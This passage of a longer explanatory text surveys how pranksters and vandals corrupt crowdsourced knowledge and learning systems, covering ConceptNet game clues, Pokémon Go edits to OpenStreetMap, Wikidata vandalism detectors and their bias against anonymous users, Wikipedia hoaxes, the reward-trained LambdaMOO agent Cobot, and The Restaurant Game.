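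An invented round shows how such a clue becomes a fact. The secret word is "flour". The narrator picks the template "it is a kind of" and types "flower", which the rules allow because it is a different word. The guesser says it aloud, types "flour", and both players score. The game then combines the secret word, the template and the clue into the record "flour is a kind of flower", with nothing to mark it as a pun. If the importer copies this record, ConceptNet gains an "is a" link between flour and flowers, and a program that has stored the fact that flowers grow in gardens may infer that flour does too.

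ConceptNet's import program checks each clue for signs of wordplay before storing it. It drops clues that sound too much like the answer, so it should reject "flower" as a clue for "flour". It also drops clues that contain words about language, such as "letter", "rhyme" or "syllable". If a narrator types "it has five letters" for "flour", the program rejects the clue because it describes the word rather than the powder.

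Both checks are forms of example-level filtering, since they examine the clue and ignore who wrote it. A sound check strict enough to catch most rhymes may also reject the true statement that you can find a mouse in a house. Neither check would stop a narrator with the secret word "liar" from typing "it is a kind of politician", a joke that works as a clue but contains no pun or spelling hint. Requiring several narrators to give the same clue wouldn't help much either. Many could think of the same joke independently, so a familiar insult may look better confirmed than an unusual fact.

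ConceptNet reports that, after filtering, the new statements were about as reliable as other statements with a score of 1. This is encouraging for data from a game in which players can win with false clues, but the standard is modest because the volunteered statements used for comparison had only minimal support. The comparison doesn't show how many false clues the filters missed or how many true ones they removed.

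It is hard to tell from ConceptNet's usefulness whether the filtering was good enough. For version 5.8, the maintainers removed offensive word associations that had come from Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary. Most of these were not pranks. A dictionary can properly explain that a word is a slur and what it refers to, but ConceptNet kept only a link between the two words. Someone who looked up an ordinary word could find a list of hateful synonyms, and language software trained on the network would learn them too.

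The maintainers used Wiktionary's own labels, such as "offensive" and "slur", to exclude many of these links, and listed others by hand. They reported that this made no significant difference in their tests of how well the network captured meaning, so the tests were evidently poor at revealing offensive links. A steady score on such tests would therefore be weak evidence that pranksters had not tampered with the database.

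### Games for checking facts

Volunteers rarely enter the same fact twice, so some developers built games in which players judge existing statements. *GECKA3D* (Cambria, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) describes an early example called FACTory. It came from Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, a common-sense database that specialists had built by hand. Players saw randomly chosen facts and judged whether each was true or false.

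A single honest judgement can be worth a lot. Suppose 75% of the statements are true, as in the Open Mind sample, and players judge correctly 90% of the time. If one player marks a statement as true, the chance that it is true rises to

0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.96

Now suppose 30% of players press "true" every time to get through the game faster. A false statement then gets a "true" vote 37% of the time instead of 10%, and the chance that an approved statement is true falls to 88%.

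Rewarding agreement would make this worse. Two players who always press "true" agree on every statement, while two careful players who are each right 90% of the time agree on only 82%. A game that treated agreement as a sign of reliability would rank the lazy pair higher. The remedy is to include plenty of test statements already known to be false.

The Concept Game, which ran on Facebook, made indiscriminate approval less rewarding in a different way. Its statements came from a program that extracted possible facts from text, and many of them were meaningless. Players watched a kind of slot machine line up concepts and relations, and had a limited time to pick out the combinations that made sense. Its creators, Herdağdelen and Baroni (2010), found that for five kinds of relation, the program and the players together produced significantly better facts than the program alone. However, the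 players were correcting a program's accidental errors, whereas a prankster might deliberately make false statements plausible.

Later researchers put the same task into more elaborate games. *Validating and Extending Semantic Knowledge Bases* (2014) reports that players of its video games checked entries more accurately than paid online workers did. One possible reason is that unpaid players have less to gain from rushing. The result is better evidence about carelessness than about sabotage, since someone who wants to spoil a database doesn't need to be paid to do it.

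Cambria and colleagues collected facts from people who design games rather than people who play them. In GECKA3D, a designer sets rules for objects, for instance that blending an orange in a blender gives orange juice, and the system stores each rule as a piece of common sense. Twenty university students and staff spent a few hours designing scenes, and five annotators judged 85.7% of the resulting facts to be reasonable, so even a small invited group produced some unreasonable ones. A hostile designer could do more harm than that figure suggests, because a rule attached to one object immediately applies to every object of the same type.

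In *Designing a single player textual GWAP for validating tacit knowledge elicitation* (GWAP stands for game with a purpose), Broscareanu, Balayn and colleagues worried that existing collections contained errors from users who only wanted to harm the data. They built a phone game to check one collection, which linked objects to rooms, such as a whisk to a kitchen. Players saw one object at a time and guessed the room. A new hint appeared after ten seconds or a wrong guess, and players lost points for wrong guesses.

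Several features of the game helped expose careless play. The server recorded each guess with its time and the hints shown so far. Buttons stayed active after a wrong guess, so a player who kept pressing the same one was easy to spot. The researchers also discarded games that lasted less than five seconds.

Broscareanu and colleagues have weaker evidence that people played seriously. Of 560 recorded answers, 168 (30%) came within three seconds of the next free hint. They concluded that about 70% of users were thinking strategically and preferred to wait when a hint was close. But hints came every ten seconds, so about 30% of answers given at random moments would also have fallen in that three-second window. Most of the players also knew the researchers, so the trial was a weak test against saboteurs.

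The scoring also causes a problem, because it rewards players for giving the answer already stored in the data. Suppose a prankster has put "whisk" under "bathroom". A new player who sees the hint and sensibly chooses "kitchen" loses points, but the record of that guess could reveal the error. A regular player who has seen the whisk before may remember that "bathroom" scores and choose it. As players gain experience, their answers may therefore increasingly confirm the prank.

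## OpenStreetMap and Wikidata: false edits that go live at once

The program that imported game clues into ConceptNet could drop a bad clue before anyone used it. OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers, and Wikidata publish edits before anyone checks them. The Wikimedia Foundation launched Wikidata in 2012 as a shared store of facts for Wikipedia and its sister projects. It holds short statements about almost anything, such as Barack Obama's date of birth. The harm from a false edit on either site depends on how long it stays up and who copies it in the meantime.

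### Fake parks for Pokémon Go

Pokémon Go is a phone game in which players walk around real places to catch virtual creatures. Its developer, Niantic, used OpenStreetMap data for both scenery and gameplay. Footpaths influenced where creatures appeared, and land use influenced which kinds appeared. A player who lived far from any park could mark nearby houses as a park in OpenStreetMap and hope that better creatures would appear there after Niantic updated its copy of the map.

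These players wanted an advantage in the game rather than attention, so they had good reason to make their edits look ordinary. A small green rectangle labelled as a park draws less suspicion than a joke street name. On its anniversary site, OpenStreetMap recalls players who added parks and points of interest that did not exist, and others who deleted schools, presumably because the game treated some kinds of area as off limits. It also says many players added real buildings and roads, and that the game brought in new editors.

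*Cartographic Vandalism in the Era of Location-Based Games* (Juhász, Novack and colleagues, 2020) examines the harmful edits and how other mappers dealt with them. Detailed interim figures come from a 2019 conference talk by Juhász, Hochmair and colleagues, *Exploring the Effects of Pokémon Go Vandalism on OpenStreetMap*.

The researchers found the harmful edits by looking for their repairs. OpenStreetMap groups edits that a user saves together into a changeset, which carries a comment. The team searched these comments for "pokemon" or a variant of it alongside "revert", "remove" or "delete". Some comments gave the number of the changeset being reversed. For the rest, the team used the history of each repaired object. If a repair had produced version 6 of a path, the team suspected the changeset that produced version 5. A few users appeared as both vandal and repairer, and the team dropped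 those it could not classify.

This method finds only false edits that a mapper noticed, repaired and blamed on Pokémon. It misses fake parks that nobody noticed, so the results probably understate both how many false edits there were and how long they lasted.

The search identified 676 vandals and 148 repairers. Half the harmful changesets were repaired within 8.5 hours and two-thirds within a day. The mean repair time was about 19 days because a minority lasted far longer, in one case about two years. The median account age was 35 minutes for vandals and 4.8 years for repairers. In the 2020 article, Juhász and colleagues concluded that individuals vandalized sporadically and for short periods, while a dedicated group kept repairing the damage and got faster at it.

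Some of the vandals may not have known that other people used the map. Mappers commented on 45% of the harmful changesets, contacting 166 vandals, 46 of whom replied. Juhász and colleagues concluded that talking to such players helps turn them into constructive mappers. This is plausible, since many players made honest edits, but 46 replies are weak evidence for it.

Volunteers also set up filters for reviewing changesets. One set flagged any account with ten or fewer changesets that created a park, pond or other feature thought to attract creatures. A volunteer who hunted for fake parks in 2019 recorded 357 cases in a spreadsheet. The volunteer later attributed a quieter period partly to the long gaps between the game's map updates, since players have less reason to cheat when they must wait months for a reward.

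The problem returned in a new form in 2024. Slashdot's *Pokemon Go Players Are Vandalizing Real Maps With Fake Data* relayed a report by the news site 404 Media that mappers had found beaches drawn beside ponds and sometimes in the middle of them. One mapper suspected that the culprits were mixing in good edits on purpose, which would force reviewers to check every change instead of reversing everything an account had done.

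Software can take over some of this checking. An early detector for OpenStreetMap used hand-written rules that checked, for example, whether a user had moved an object more than 11 metres and how many objects that user had created before. *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* (2022) introduced OVID, a model that instead learns from examples, using the location, the user's behaviour and the content of the edit. According to the paper, few automated methods existed for OpenStreetMap, partly because of a lack of labelled examples.

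### How much of Wikidata was vandalism

Researchers studying Wikidata had more examples to work with because its administrators had unintentionally labelled vandalism by reversing it. In *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases*, Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2015) searched the 24 million edits made by hand up to November 2014, excluding those by approved bots, for uses of rollback, a button that reverses a user's latest run of edits to an entry. Wikidata's guidelines reserved rollback for vandalism and test edits. Only about 200 administrators and other trusted editors could use it, so a vandal would have had to win the community's trust before tampering with the labels.

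Trusted editors had rolled back 103,205 edits, or 0.4% of the total. To check how well rollbacks identified vandalism, a reviewer examined 1,000 of the rolled-back edits and judged 86% to be vandalism. Of another 1,000 edits that nobody had visibly reversed, 11 were vandalism.

Eleven in a thousand is a low rate, but it applies to nearly the whole database. By 2016 the collection had grown to 82 million edits, of which 198,147 had been rolled back. Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2017), in *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017*, estimated that it contained a further 800,000 acts of vandalism that had not been labelled. If so, the rollbacks that researchers used as labels covered fewer than one in five acts of vandalism. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few cases, but most of the vandalism still seems to have gone unlabelled. Some of it had probably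 been repaired by other means.

In the 2015 collection, about 57% of the labelled vandalism was in text such as names and descriptions, which appear at the top of an entry and accept anything a user types. Another 40% was in statements and links. The footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's entry was vandalised most, with 47 incidents, but 70% of incidents were the only one in their entry's history, so locking celebrities' entries would have prevented very little. Vandals also showed a marked interest in entries that help generate important Wikipedia pages. Those entries have little appeal for ordinary readers, so Heindorf and colleagues suspected that many vandals were trying to exploit the connection to Wikipedia.

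Anonymous users, whom Wikidata identified only by their internet address, made 86% of the labelled vandalism. But only 12% of anonymous edits were vandalism, so banning anonymous editing would have blocked nearly eight other edits for each act of vandalism it prevented. An address's record was also a poor guide, since about 59% of anonymous vandalism came from addresses with no earlier vandalism in the collection.

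### What gives a false edit away

*Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2016) describes a detector that used 47 measurements, or features, of each edit. Twenty-seven covered the edit's content, such as its share of capital letters, its longest run of a repeated character and whether it contained a web address. The other 20 covered its context, such as whether the user had registered, how many entries the user had edited before and how many people had edited the entry being edited. For anonymous users, the internet address also gave an approximate location.

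The share of words on a list of 1,383 offensive English terms was barely better than guessing at identifying vandalism, presumably because so few edits contained any. The name of a language was more informative. Editors had rolled back 6.6% of edits containing one, compared with 0.3% of other edits with a comment to analyse. Wikidata's form invited users to "enter a description in English", and some newcomers typed the word "English", so the detector picked up honest mistakes as well as vandalism.

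The tool used to make an edit also helped identify vandalism. Some volunteers used the Wikidata Game, a game with a purpose that shows part of a Wikipedia page and asks, for instance, whether the page is about a person. Only 0.03% of edits made with this game and similar tools were labelled vandalism, about a tenth of the rate for edits with no tag. Players who choose between fixed answers have little opportunity to enter a joke, though people who use such tools may also be more committed to the project.

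The detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.991, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen act of vandalism a higher score than a randomly chosen good edit. Guessing gives 0.5. But it reached only 0.491 on PR-AUC, another standard measure, which is roughly the share of flagged edits that really are vandalism, averaged over every level of strictness.

The second figure is lower because vandalism is rare. If 400 of 100,000 edits are vandalism, a detector that catches 90% of the vandalism and wrongly flags 2% of the good edits will flag 360 bad edits and 1,992 good ones, so only 15% of its flags are right. The flags are still a great help to a volunteer deciding what to check first, but a program that reversed every flagged edit would undo more than five good edits for each bad one.

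The detector's PR-AUC was 0.575 for names and descriptions but only 0.216 for statements and links, the structured facts that question-answering programs rely on. A false occupation chosen from Wikidata's own entries is well formed, so it is harder to spot than random keystrokes in a description. Judging a user's consecutive edits to an entry together raised the overall PR-AUC from 0.430 to 0.491.

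In a 2017 competition, five teams had to score edits in near real time, without seeing later ones. Heindorf and colleagues reported that the best entry had a ROC-AUC of 0.947 and a PR-AUC of 0.458. These figures come from newer data, so they are not evidence that detection had become worse.

### Honest newcomers under suspicion

The context features were about twice as useful as the content features on the stricter measure. Using them amounts to a form of user-level filtering, which researchers later applied to trolls in dialogue data, and it can bias the detector against anonymous users. Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing Vandalism Detection Models at Wikidata*, found that the 2016 detector gave good edits by anonymous users an average vandalism score 311 times as high as good edits by registered users. In one case, an anonymous user and a registered user both entered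 that the German politician Guido Westerwelle died in Cologne, and the anonymous user's edit scored 900 times as high.

Some of this apparent bias came from faulty labels, since some anonymous edits counted as good were unlabelled vandalism. After checking a sample of 1,000 edits by hand, the researchers lowered their estimate of the ratio from 311 to 143.

The human reviewers were biased too. In a hand-checked sample of 1,103 good edits, trusted editors had wrongly rolled back 103 of the 126 by anonymous users, but only 42 of the 977 by registered users. These proportions do not apply to Wikidata as a whole, because the researchers had drawn half of the original sample from rolled-back edits, but the difference between the two groups is still far too large to be chance. A detector trained on reviewers' decisions also learns their bias, then directs their attention to the same people again.

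Heindorf and colleagues built an alternative detector that ignored who the user was, which cut the bias ratio from 311 to 12. It had a PR-AUC of 0.316 on a test limited to statements that link two entries. Some bias remained because anonymous users tend to edit different things than registered users do.

Earlier research found that newcomers whose edits are reversed are more likely to leave. Treating every account less than an hour old as suspect would have caught most of the vandals among Pokémon Go players, but it would also have put off players who had just added their first real footpath.

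The better a detector can assess an edit's content, the less it has to rely on information about the editor. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) presents Graph2Text, a detector that writes every change out in words. Wikidata stores a statement as a string of identifiers, which is of little use to a language model, so Graph2Text replaces them with their English labels. For a real piece of vandalism from 2017, the model might receive "Bulgaria", "anthem" and "Despacito". A model trained on a wide range of text has some chance of recognising a pop song as an unlikely national anthem. A second program then combines the model's output with information about the edit and the user.

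Trokhymovych and colleagues tested Graph2Text on three months of edits from 2023. Volunteers would have had to review 29% of edits to find 99% of the vandalism with Graph2Text, and 55% with ORES, the detector Wikidata had relied on since 2016. Graph2Text also beat ORES on a separate sample that an experienced editor labelled by hand.

A version without user information performed about as well as one without content information, which had not been true of earlier detectors. It was also the fairest, flagging anonymous edits 2.1 times as often as registered ones, compared with 4.4 times for the full Graph2Text system and 5.7 times for ORES. Even a fair detector would flag anonymous edits more often, because they contain more vandalism. The team chose the full system because it was more accurate.

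When the paper appeared in 2025, ORES was still in use, and Graph2Text needed testing with editors and a community discussion before it could replace ORES. Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, and Wikimedia's servers had no graphics processors for running models, which ruled out most large language models. Vandalism in other languages stayed up more than twice as long as vandalism in English, yet Graph2Text brought its largest improvement in English. The team published its code so that the community could inspect it, accepting that vandals could also use it to design edits that escape detection.

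### Hoaxes that survive the first day

Detectors and reviewers usually get one good chance to catch a false contribution, soon after it arrives. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) measured what happens afterwards, using 21,218 hoax articles from the English Wikipedia. They described people, places or events that did not exist, and editors had flagged them as hoaxes and deleted them after a discussion.

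Since November 2007, trusted volunteers have patrolled new Wikipedia articles, usually within an hour. Kumar and colleagues measured how long each hoax survived from that check until someone flagged it. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour and 92% within a day, and only 1% lasted more than a year.

The 8% of hoaxes that survived the first day had a 90% chance of lasting at least one more day, a 50% chance of lasting another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. Their odds were better because the clumsy hoaxes disappear first, leaving the more convincing ones, and by then patrollers have moved on to newer articles.

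Some hoaxes survived even though people were reading them. Most hoaxes that lasted a week attracted only a few views a day, but 375 had more than 1,000 views in total and 24 had more than 10,000. An article about the Bicholim conflict, an invented war, held Wikipedia's official "good article" status for about five years before editors exposed it in 2012.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether people could spot a hoax by reading it. They showed volunteers one hoax and one real article and asked which was which, without letting them search the web. The volunteers were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier scored 86% on the same pairs. People tended to trust articles that were long and well formatted, while the classifier also used how often other articles mentioned the subject and the article creator's previous contributions. People who created hoaxes had often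 registered just beforehand.

Some hoaxers seem to have prepared for the first of those checks. When other articles mentioned the invented subject, an anonymous user had often added the mention shortly before the hoax appeared. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), which pairs 311 hoaxes with real articles for training detectors, says hoaxes are hard to detect because they follow Wikipedia's official style guidelines.

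These survival figures cover only hoaxes that someone eventually found. Kumar and colleagues ran their classifier over Wikipedia's history and found others that nobody had noticed, so the true share of long-lived hoaxes must be higher than 1%.

### Copies that outlast the repair

False edits to Wikidata can reach people who never visit the site. Trokhymovych and colleagues recount that a vandal listed "Despacito" as Bulgaria's national anthem, and that iPhone users who asked for the anthem in 2017 were given the song's title. Anyone could correct the entry on Wikidata, but if a phone's answers come from a stored copy, they stay wrong until the copy is refreshed.

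If a false statement stays up for ten minutes and a voice assistant copies the database once a day, the chance that the assistant copies the false statement is 10 in 1,440, or about 0.7%. If it does, it repeats the falsehood for a whole day. On average, each false statement therefore leads to ten minutes of wrong answers, the same as if the assistant had consulted the database live. Copying less often makes these errors rarer but longer, and there are many chances for one to occur in a database that is vandalized thousands of times a month.

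For a system that copies the map occasionally, as Pokémon Go did, the median repair time is a misleading guide to how many false edits a copy will contain. That number depends on how many false edits are made each day and how long they last on average. If players add one fake park a day and the mean survival is 19 days, as in the OpenStreetMap figures, a copy will contain about 19 fake parks. If every fake park lasted only the median of 8.5 hours, a copy would usually contain none. Nearly all of the 19 are the rare ones that mappers took weeks or months to notice.

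Ignoring edits less than a day old would protect a service that reads the map continuously from about two-thirds of the fake parks, since mappers remove that many within a day. It would help a service that copies the map only occasionally much less, because only about one of the 19 fake parks in its copy would be less than a day old. That service's operators would do better to compare each new copy with the previous one and inspect the new parks.

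Some copies are never refreshed. One Wikipedia hoax invented an Aboriginal Australian god named Jar'Edo Wens. Kumar and colleagues note that at least one non-fiction book had listed him as real by the time editors discovered the hoax in March 2015. A reader who found the name in both Wikipedia and the book would have seen two sources agree only because one had copied the other.

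## Cobot: a virtual-world agent rewarded and punished by its users

Users of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world, rewarded or punished the actions of a program called Cobot, which then changed how often it took those actions. Their influence was less direct than that of volunteers who edit the content of a map or an encyclopedia themselves.

Pavel Curtis founded LambdaMOO in 1990 at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California. It takes the form of a mansion whose rooms were built and described by its users. People in the same room can talk, and they can act by typing verbs. For example, typing "comfort buster" comforts Buster in front of everyone present. In 2000 the world had nearly 5,000 active accounts, and many regulars had known each other for years.

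Researchers at AT&T Labs built Cobot. From September 1999 it spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held between five and twenty users. Its first job, described in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2000), was to count who did what to whom and to answer questions such as "who acts like me". It could also chat in a limited way, by replying with sentences from documents the researchers had chosen, starting with the Unabomber's manifesto. Users soon directed more than twice as many actions at Cobot as at anyone else in the room, but with few exceptions it only responded to what people did to it.

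### How the training worked

On 10 May 2000 the researchers began letting Cobot act unprompted. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gave it nine actions to choose from:

- staying silent
- starting a topic, in four ways: announcing that it wanted to discuss sports or politics, or quoting the sports or politics pages of the *Boston Globe*
- starting a "roll call", in two ways: this was a local word game in which someone announced, say, "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and anyone who agreed joined in
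- commenting on the mood of the room
- introducing two users whom it had not seen interact

Every few minutes Cobot picked one of these actions at random, favouring the ones it had learned to value. Users could then type "reward" or "punish". Cobot applied this feedback to its most recent action and adjusted its preferences accordingly. It also counted verbs that people already used to show approval or disapproval, such as "hug" and "spank", but gave them less weight, presumably because people often used them in play.

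This rule could make Cobot learn the wrong thing from honest feedback. Cobot still chatted and answered questions throughout the experiment, and it did not tell users which of its remarks they could train. A user who enjoyed a chat reply and typed "reward" might be rewarding a roll call from three minutes earlier.

### A separate value function for each user

A value function estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. Cobot learned a separate value function for each user, rather than a single one from everybody's feedback, and combined those of the users present whenever it had to act.

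They had three reasons. People's tastes differ, so Cobot needed to know who was in the room. It also had to learn from fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month, and a single function that took account of which of some 250 users were present would have needed far more. Finally, they expected a few users to supply far more than their share of the training, and did not want those users' preferences to determine how Cobot behaved for everyone else in the Living Room.

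Suppose Cobot has only two actions, roll calls and comments on the room. Ann gives 80 pieces of feedback, all favouring roll calls. Ben and Cal give 10 each, all favouring comments. A system that pooled this feedback and chose actions in proportion to it would start roll calls 80% of the time, whoever was present. If Ann gave twice as much feedback, that would rise to 89%.

Now suppose Cobot learns a separate policy for each of them and averages the policies of those present. Each policy chooses that person's favourite action 90% of the time. With all three in the room, Cobot starts roll calls (90 + 10 + 10) / 3, or about 37%, of the time. This falls to 10% when Ann leaves and rises to 90% when she is alone with Cobot. Doubling her feedback makes hardly any difference, because her policy already reflects her preference.

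Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the theory behind this. A user who hands out rewards twice as large as another's should not get twice the control, and this could easily have happened with Cobot, which added up the feedback when someone typed "reward" repeatedly after one action. In Shelton's scheme the probability of taking action a in situation x is

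π(x, a) = Σₛ αₛ(x) vₛ(x, a) / Σₛ αₛ(x)

The sums run over the users present. The term vₛ(x, a) is the share of user s's vote that goes to action a, and αₛ(x) is how much of that user's influence goes to situation x. Each user's α values add up to 1 over all situations, so users can concentrate their influence on the situations that matter most to them but can't increase its total.

Even when votes are equal, a user can gain by exaggerating their preferences. In Shelton's example, one user wants only action A and another wants an equal mix of A and B. If the system learned votes directly from rewards, the second user could get the mix by rewarding B until their whole vote went to B, balancing the first user's vote for A. But if the first user then left, the system would do only B, which nobody wanted. Shelton's method therefore estimates what each user actually wants, then calculates the vote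 that serves each of them best given the others' votes. The second user doesn't need to exaggerate, because the system shifts their vote toward B for them and stops doing so when the first user leaves.

Shelton concluded that no user could do better by lying about their preferences. This holds only if the other votes stay the same, and a false preference might still benefit a user by changing how the system votes for everyone else. The result also offers no protection against a prankster who really wants the most annoying action, because that person has no need to lie and gets the same share of influence as anyone else.

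The tests of this method used small simulated problems. In one, an agent could go around either of two loops that met in the middle, and each of two users rewarded a different loop. Shelton noted that averaging the two users' ideal policies would leave the agent moving back and forth near the middle, while the calculated votes made it pick a loop at random and complete it. The papers on Cobot say it acted on a mixture of the policies of the users present, and refer to Shelton for the details.

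### Five months in the Living Room

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions of its own, about one every three and a half minutes. Users rewarded or punished only 3,171 of them, or 5%. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer and 15 responded to 50 or more. Isbell and colleagues called the most dedicated trainers Cobot's "parents". One of them, User M, responded to 594 actions, nearly a fifth of those that received feedback.

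Cobot learned almost nothing for most users, and its policies for them stayed close to choosing evenly among the nine actions. Its policies for the few users with clear preferences matched their feedback. User M liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for M chose them 99% of the time. User S responded to only 69 actions and preferred comments on the room. Cobot's policy for S chose these comments 38% of the time, compared with 11% under an even choice.

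Some of the learned preferences depended on context. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly after several had already happened. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was usually alone and acted more often than in public, and trained it there. If Cobot had pooled all users' feedback into one function, anyone could have used that room to retrain it for the whole community, quickly and without others seeing.

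When M or S was in the Living Room, Cobot's behaviour shifted markedly towards that user's preferences. It became more even again when they left. The separate value functions therefore worked as intended, at least in confining these two users' tastes to the times when they were present.

A dedicated trainer's influence while in the room is less clear, but it can be roughly estimated. Two of the nine actions were roll calls, so a user whose policy favored no action would get them 22% of the time. If Cobot averaged everyone's policies equally, M's arrival would raise that to 38% in a room with four such users and to 26% in a room with nineteen. Users who had never trained Cobot diluted M's influence without opposing it.

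This limit applies to each account, and one person may control several. In a room of ten, five accounts trained like M's would bring roll calls to 61%.

### Why average reward fell

Researchers usually judge this kind of learning by whether the average reward rises. Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, even though its behaviour had come to match what its most active trainers wanted. Isbell and colleagues gave two explanations.

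One problem was that users' tastes changed. LambdaMOO's users prized novelty, and the researchers had often seen a new object become popular and then irritating. Users might reward Cobot for a roll call in May and punish it for the same thing in September, so it had to learn preferences that kept changing.

The other was that once Cobot behaved as users wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. Suppose half of Cobot's actions are good and a user rewards every good one, which makes 50 rewards per 100 actions. If Cobot improves until 90 are good, but the user now rewards only one good action in ten, the total drops to nine.

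Both M and S gave less feedback as the experiment went on, which fits this explanation. The decline would also fit boredom, and the researchers could not easily tell the two apart, since in both cases the user stops typing.

Silence matters more when some contributors are hostile. If 95 contented users each respond to one action in a hundred, and five pranksters respond to every action, an average action draws about one honest response and five false ones. A system that pooled the feedback would learn mostly from the pranksters. Keeping a separate value function for each user protects against this to some extent, because what Cobot has learned about a contented user remains after that user stops giving feedback.

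Average reward would be a poor alarm for sabotage too. A prankster who keeps rewarding Cobot's most irritating action pushes the average up.

### Teasing, noise and the power to ignore

Some users were rude to Cobot well before it could learn from them. When it greeted a user called Ratman as a "special playmate", Ratman spat at it. On another occasion he put it over his knee and spanked it, which would have counted as a mild punishment after May 2000. After Cobot quoted the Unabomber at other users, they interrogated it about whether it was a communist. Isbell and colleagues mention that some users chose their words to keep Cobot on topic, while others revelled in its failure to understand.

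Most of this seems to have been affectionate. In *Rude Bot Rises* (2016), an episode of the podcast Flash Forward, Isbell recalled people arguing with Cobot for hours and unknowingly helping it to appear smart. He called this an "assisted Turing test", after the test in which a machine tries to pass for a human.

Friendly users could also distort the training. Cobot published rankings, and users competed to climb its list of favourite playmates or to become the "most hugged". One user, Sparklebug, boasted of working hard to overtake Isbell's character. Once Cobot began to treat hugs as rewards, a hug meant to improve someone's ranking would also have reinforced whatever Cobot had last done. The lower weight on playful verbs would have reduced this effect.

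Users could do little to teach Cobot to say offensive things, because its chat came from the researchers' documents and rewards changed only how often it chose each of the nine actions. The main exception was the roll call, which Cobot built from a noun or phrase in a recent remark. A prankster who typed an insult at the right moment might have seen Cobot repeat it to the room, though Cobot would not have learned to say it.

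Another kind of learning was more exposed to manipulation. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a later and longer account, describes how Cobot chose its response to a user's gesture by recalling how other people had responded to that user. This was useful with "zap", a static shock that some users gave as a friendly greeting and others gave to show extreme displeasure. It also meant that a clique who always answered one person's hugs with a slap could have taught Cobot to do the same, though the researchers report no such case.

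Noise was the form of abuse that caused real trouble, because users could flood the Living Room by asking Cobot one question after another aloud. The researchers had tried to keep Cobot unobtrusive by making it whisper most answers and limiting how often it could act on its own. They also added a "silence" verb that let any user stop it from speaking aloud to anyone for a random length of time. When these measures proved inadequate, they let a group of trusted regulars make Cobot ignore a particular player. It would then stop interacting with that player, except to mention occasionally that it was ignoring them.

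Isbell and colleagues described these policies as the minimum necessary. Some users still complained about the extra noise, and others that Cobot had changed how people behaved in the Living Room. The power to ignore a player resembles user-level filtering, but it was meant to keep the room bearable, not to clean the training data.

Nobody ran a controlled test of sabotage on Cobot, for example by planting accounts that rewarded unpopular actions and comparing separate value functions with a pooled one. The researchers also did not sort feedback into sincere and mischievous, and it is hard to see how they could have. User M may have loved roll calls or may have enjoyed inflicting them on people like User O, and Cobot would have learned the same policy either way.

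## The Restaurant Game, LIGHT and Forza: game characters that copy players

Cobot's users could reward or punish its actions, but they could not teach it a new one. Characters in some other games learn by imitating what recorded players did in similar situations. Nobody has to label the recordings, because whatever the player did next counts as the right answer. If a player acting as a customer sits down and then steals the cash register, that becomes an example of what customers do after sitting down, just as picking up a menu would.

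The effect of a bad example depends partly on how the character uses the recordings. Suppose 5% of recorded customers steal. A character that always takes the most common action will never steal. One that picks actions in proportion to how often people took them will steal on about one visit in 20. A restaurant with 20 such customers has a 64% chance of at least one theft. A character that copies a single person from start to finish will steal if that person did.

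### Anonymous waitresses and customers

Orkin and Roy (2007), of the MIT Media Lab, tried to teach computer characters how people behave in a restaurant without writing a script by hand. In February 2007 they released *The Restaurant Game*, an online game that paired strangers as waitress and customer. Players had only vague goals, to earn money or have dinner, and could pick up or bite almost anything except the furniture. By late June, 3,355 people had completed 5,200 games. An average game lasted ten minutes and contained about 85 physical actions and 40 lines of typed conversation.

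Players could not see even their partner's username. Orkin and Roy wanted people to feel free to act a part, and anonymity removed any stigma from unusual choices. It also let players spoil a stranger's game without harming their own reputation. Quite a few players acted out stealing the cash register. Some recognised the software the game ran on and tried its cheat commands, including one called "suicide" that wrecked the scene by killing a character and bringing it back.

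The researchers counted a game as complete if both players had typed something and at least one had filled in a survey afterwards. This rule removed people who left at once, but a joker could easily meet it. The survey asked players to guess what their partner was like in real life, including how honest and considerate they were, and the game built a profile of each player from these answers. Orkin and Roy could have used these profiles to filter the data by player, but mention them only as an incentive to play again.

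### Scoring a game by how typical it is

From the recordings, Orkin and Roy built a model of which actions and words usually follow which. In their example, customers sat down and then looked at the menu in 3,000 games, and in 1,000 of those they went on to eat. The estimated probability that a customer who has just done the first two things will eat next is therefore

P(eat | sit, look at menu) = 1,000 / 3,000 = 0.33

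Now suppose that in 60 of the 3,000 games the customer looked at the menu and then grabbed the cash register. The model gives the theft a probability of 0.02. Because it counts games and not events, a customer who grabs the register 50 times in one game adds only one to the count. The same player could still add to the count in another game, and the average player took part in about three.

The model scores a complete game by combining the probabilities of its steps. The probability of each physical action depends on the three actions before it, and the probability of each word depends on the word before it. The waitress and customer have separate models. A sequence that never appeared in the recordings gets a small probability, estimated from shorter sequences, because otherwise a single new action would reduce the whole game's probability to zero. Words make up 75% of the final score and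 actions 25%, the mixture that best matched human judgement when the researchers tuned the system on 100 games.

The main test used 300 games that were not used to build the model. Ten people read 30 games each and rated how typical each game was of a real restaurant, from 1 to 7. The raters were consistent with one another on ten games that they all read. The correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was 0.576, far too high to be chance. Squaring it gives 0.33, so the scores account for about a third of the variation in the ratings. They are therefore useful for sorting thousands of games but unreliable for judging a single game.

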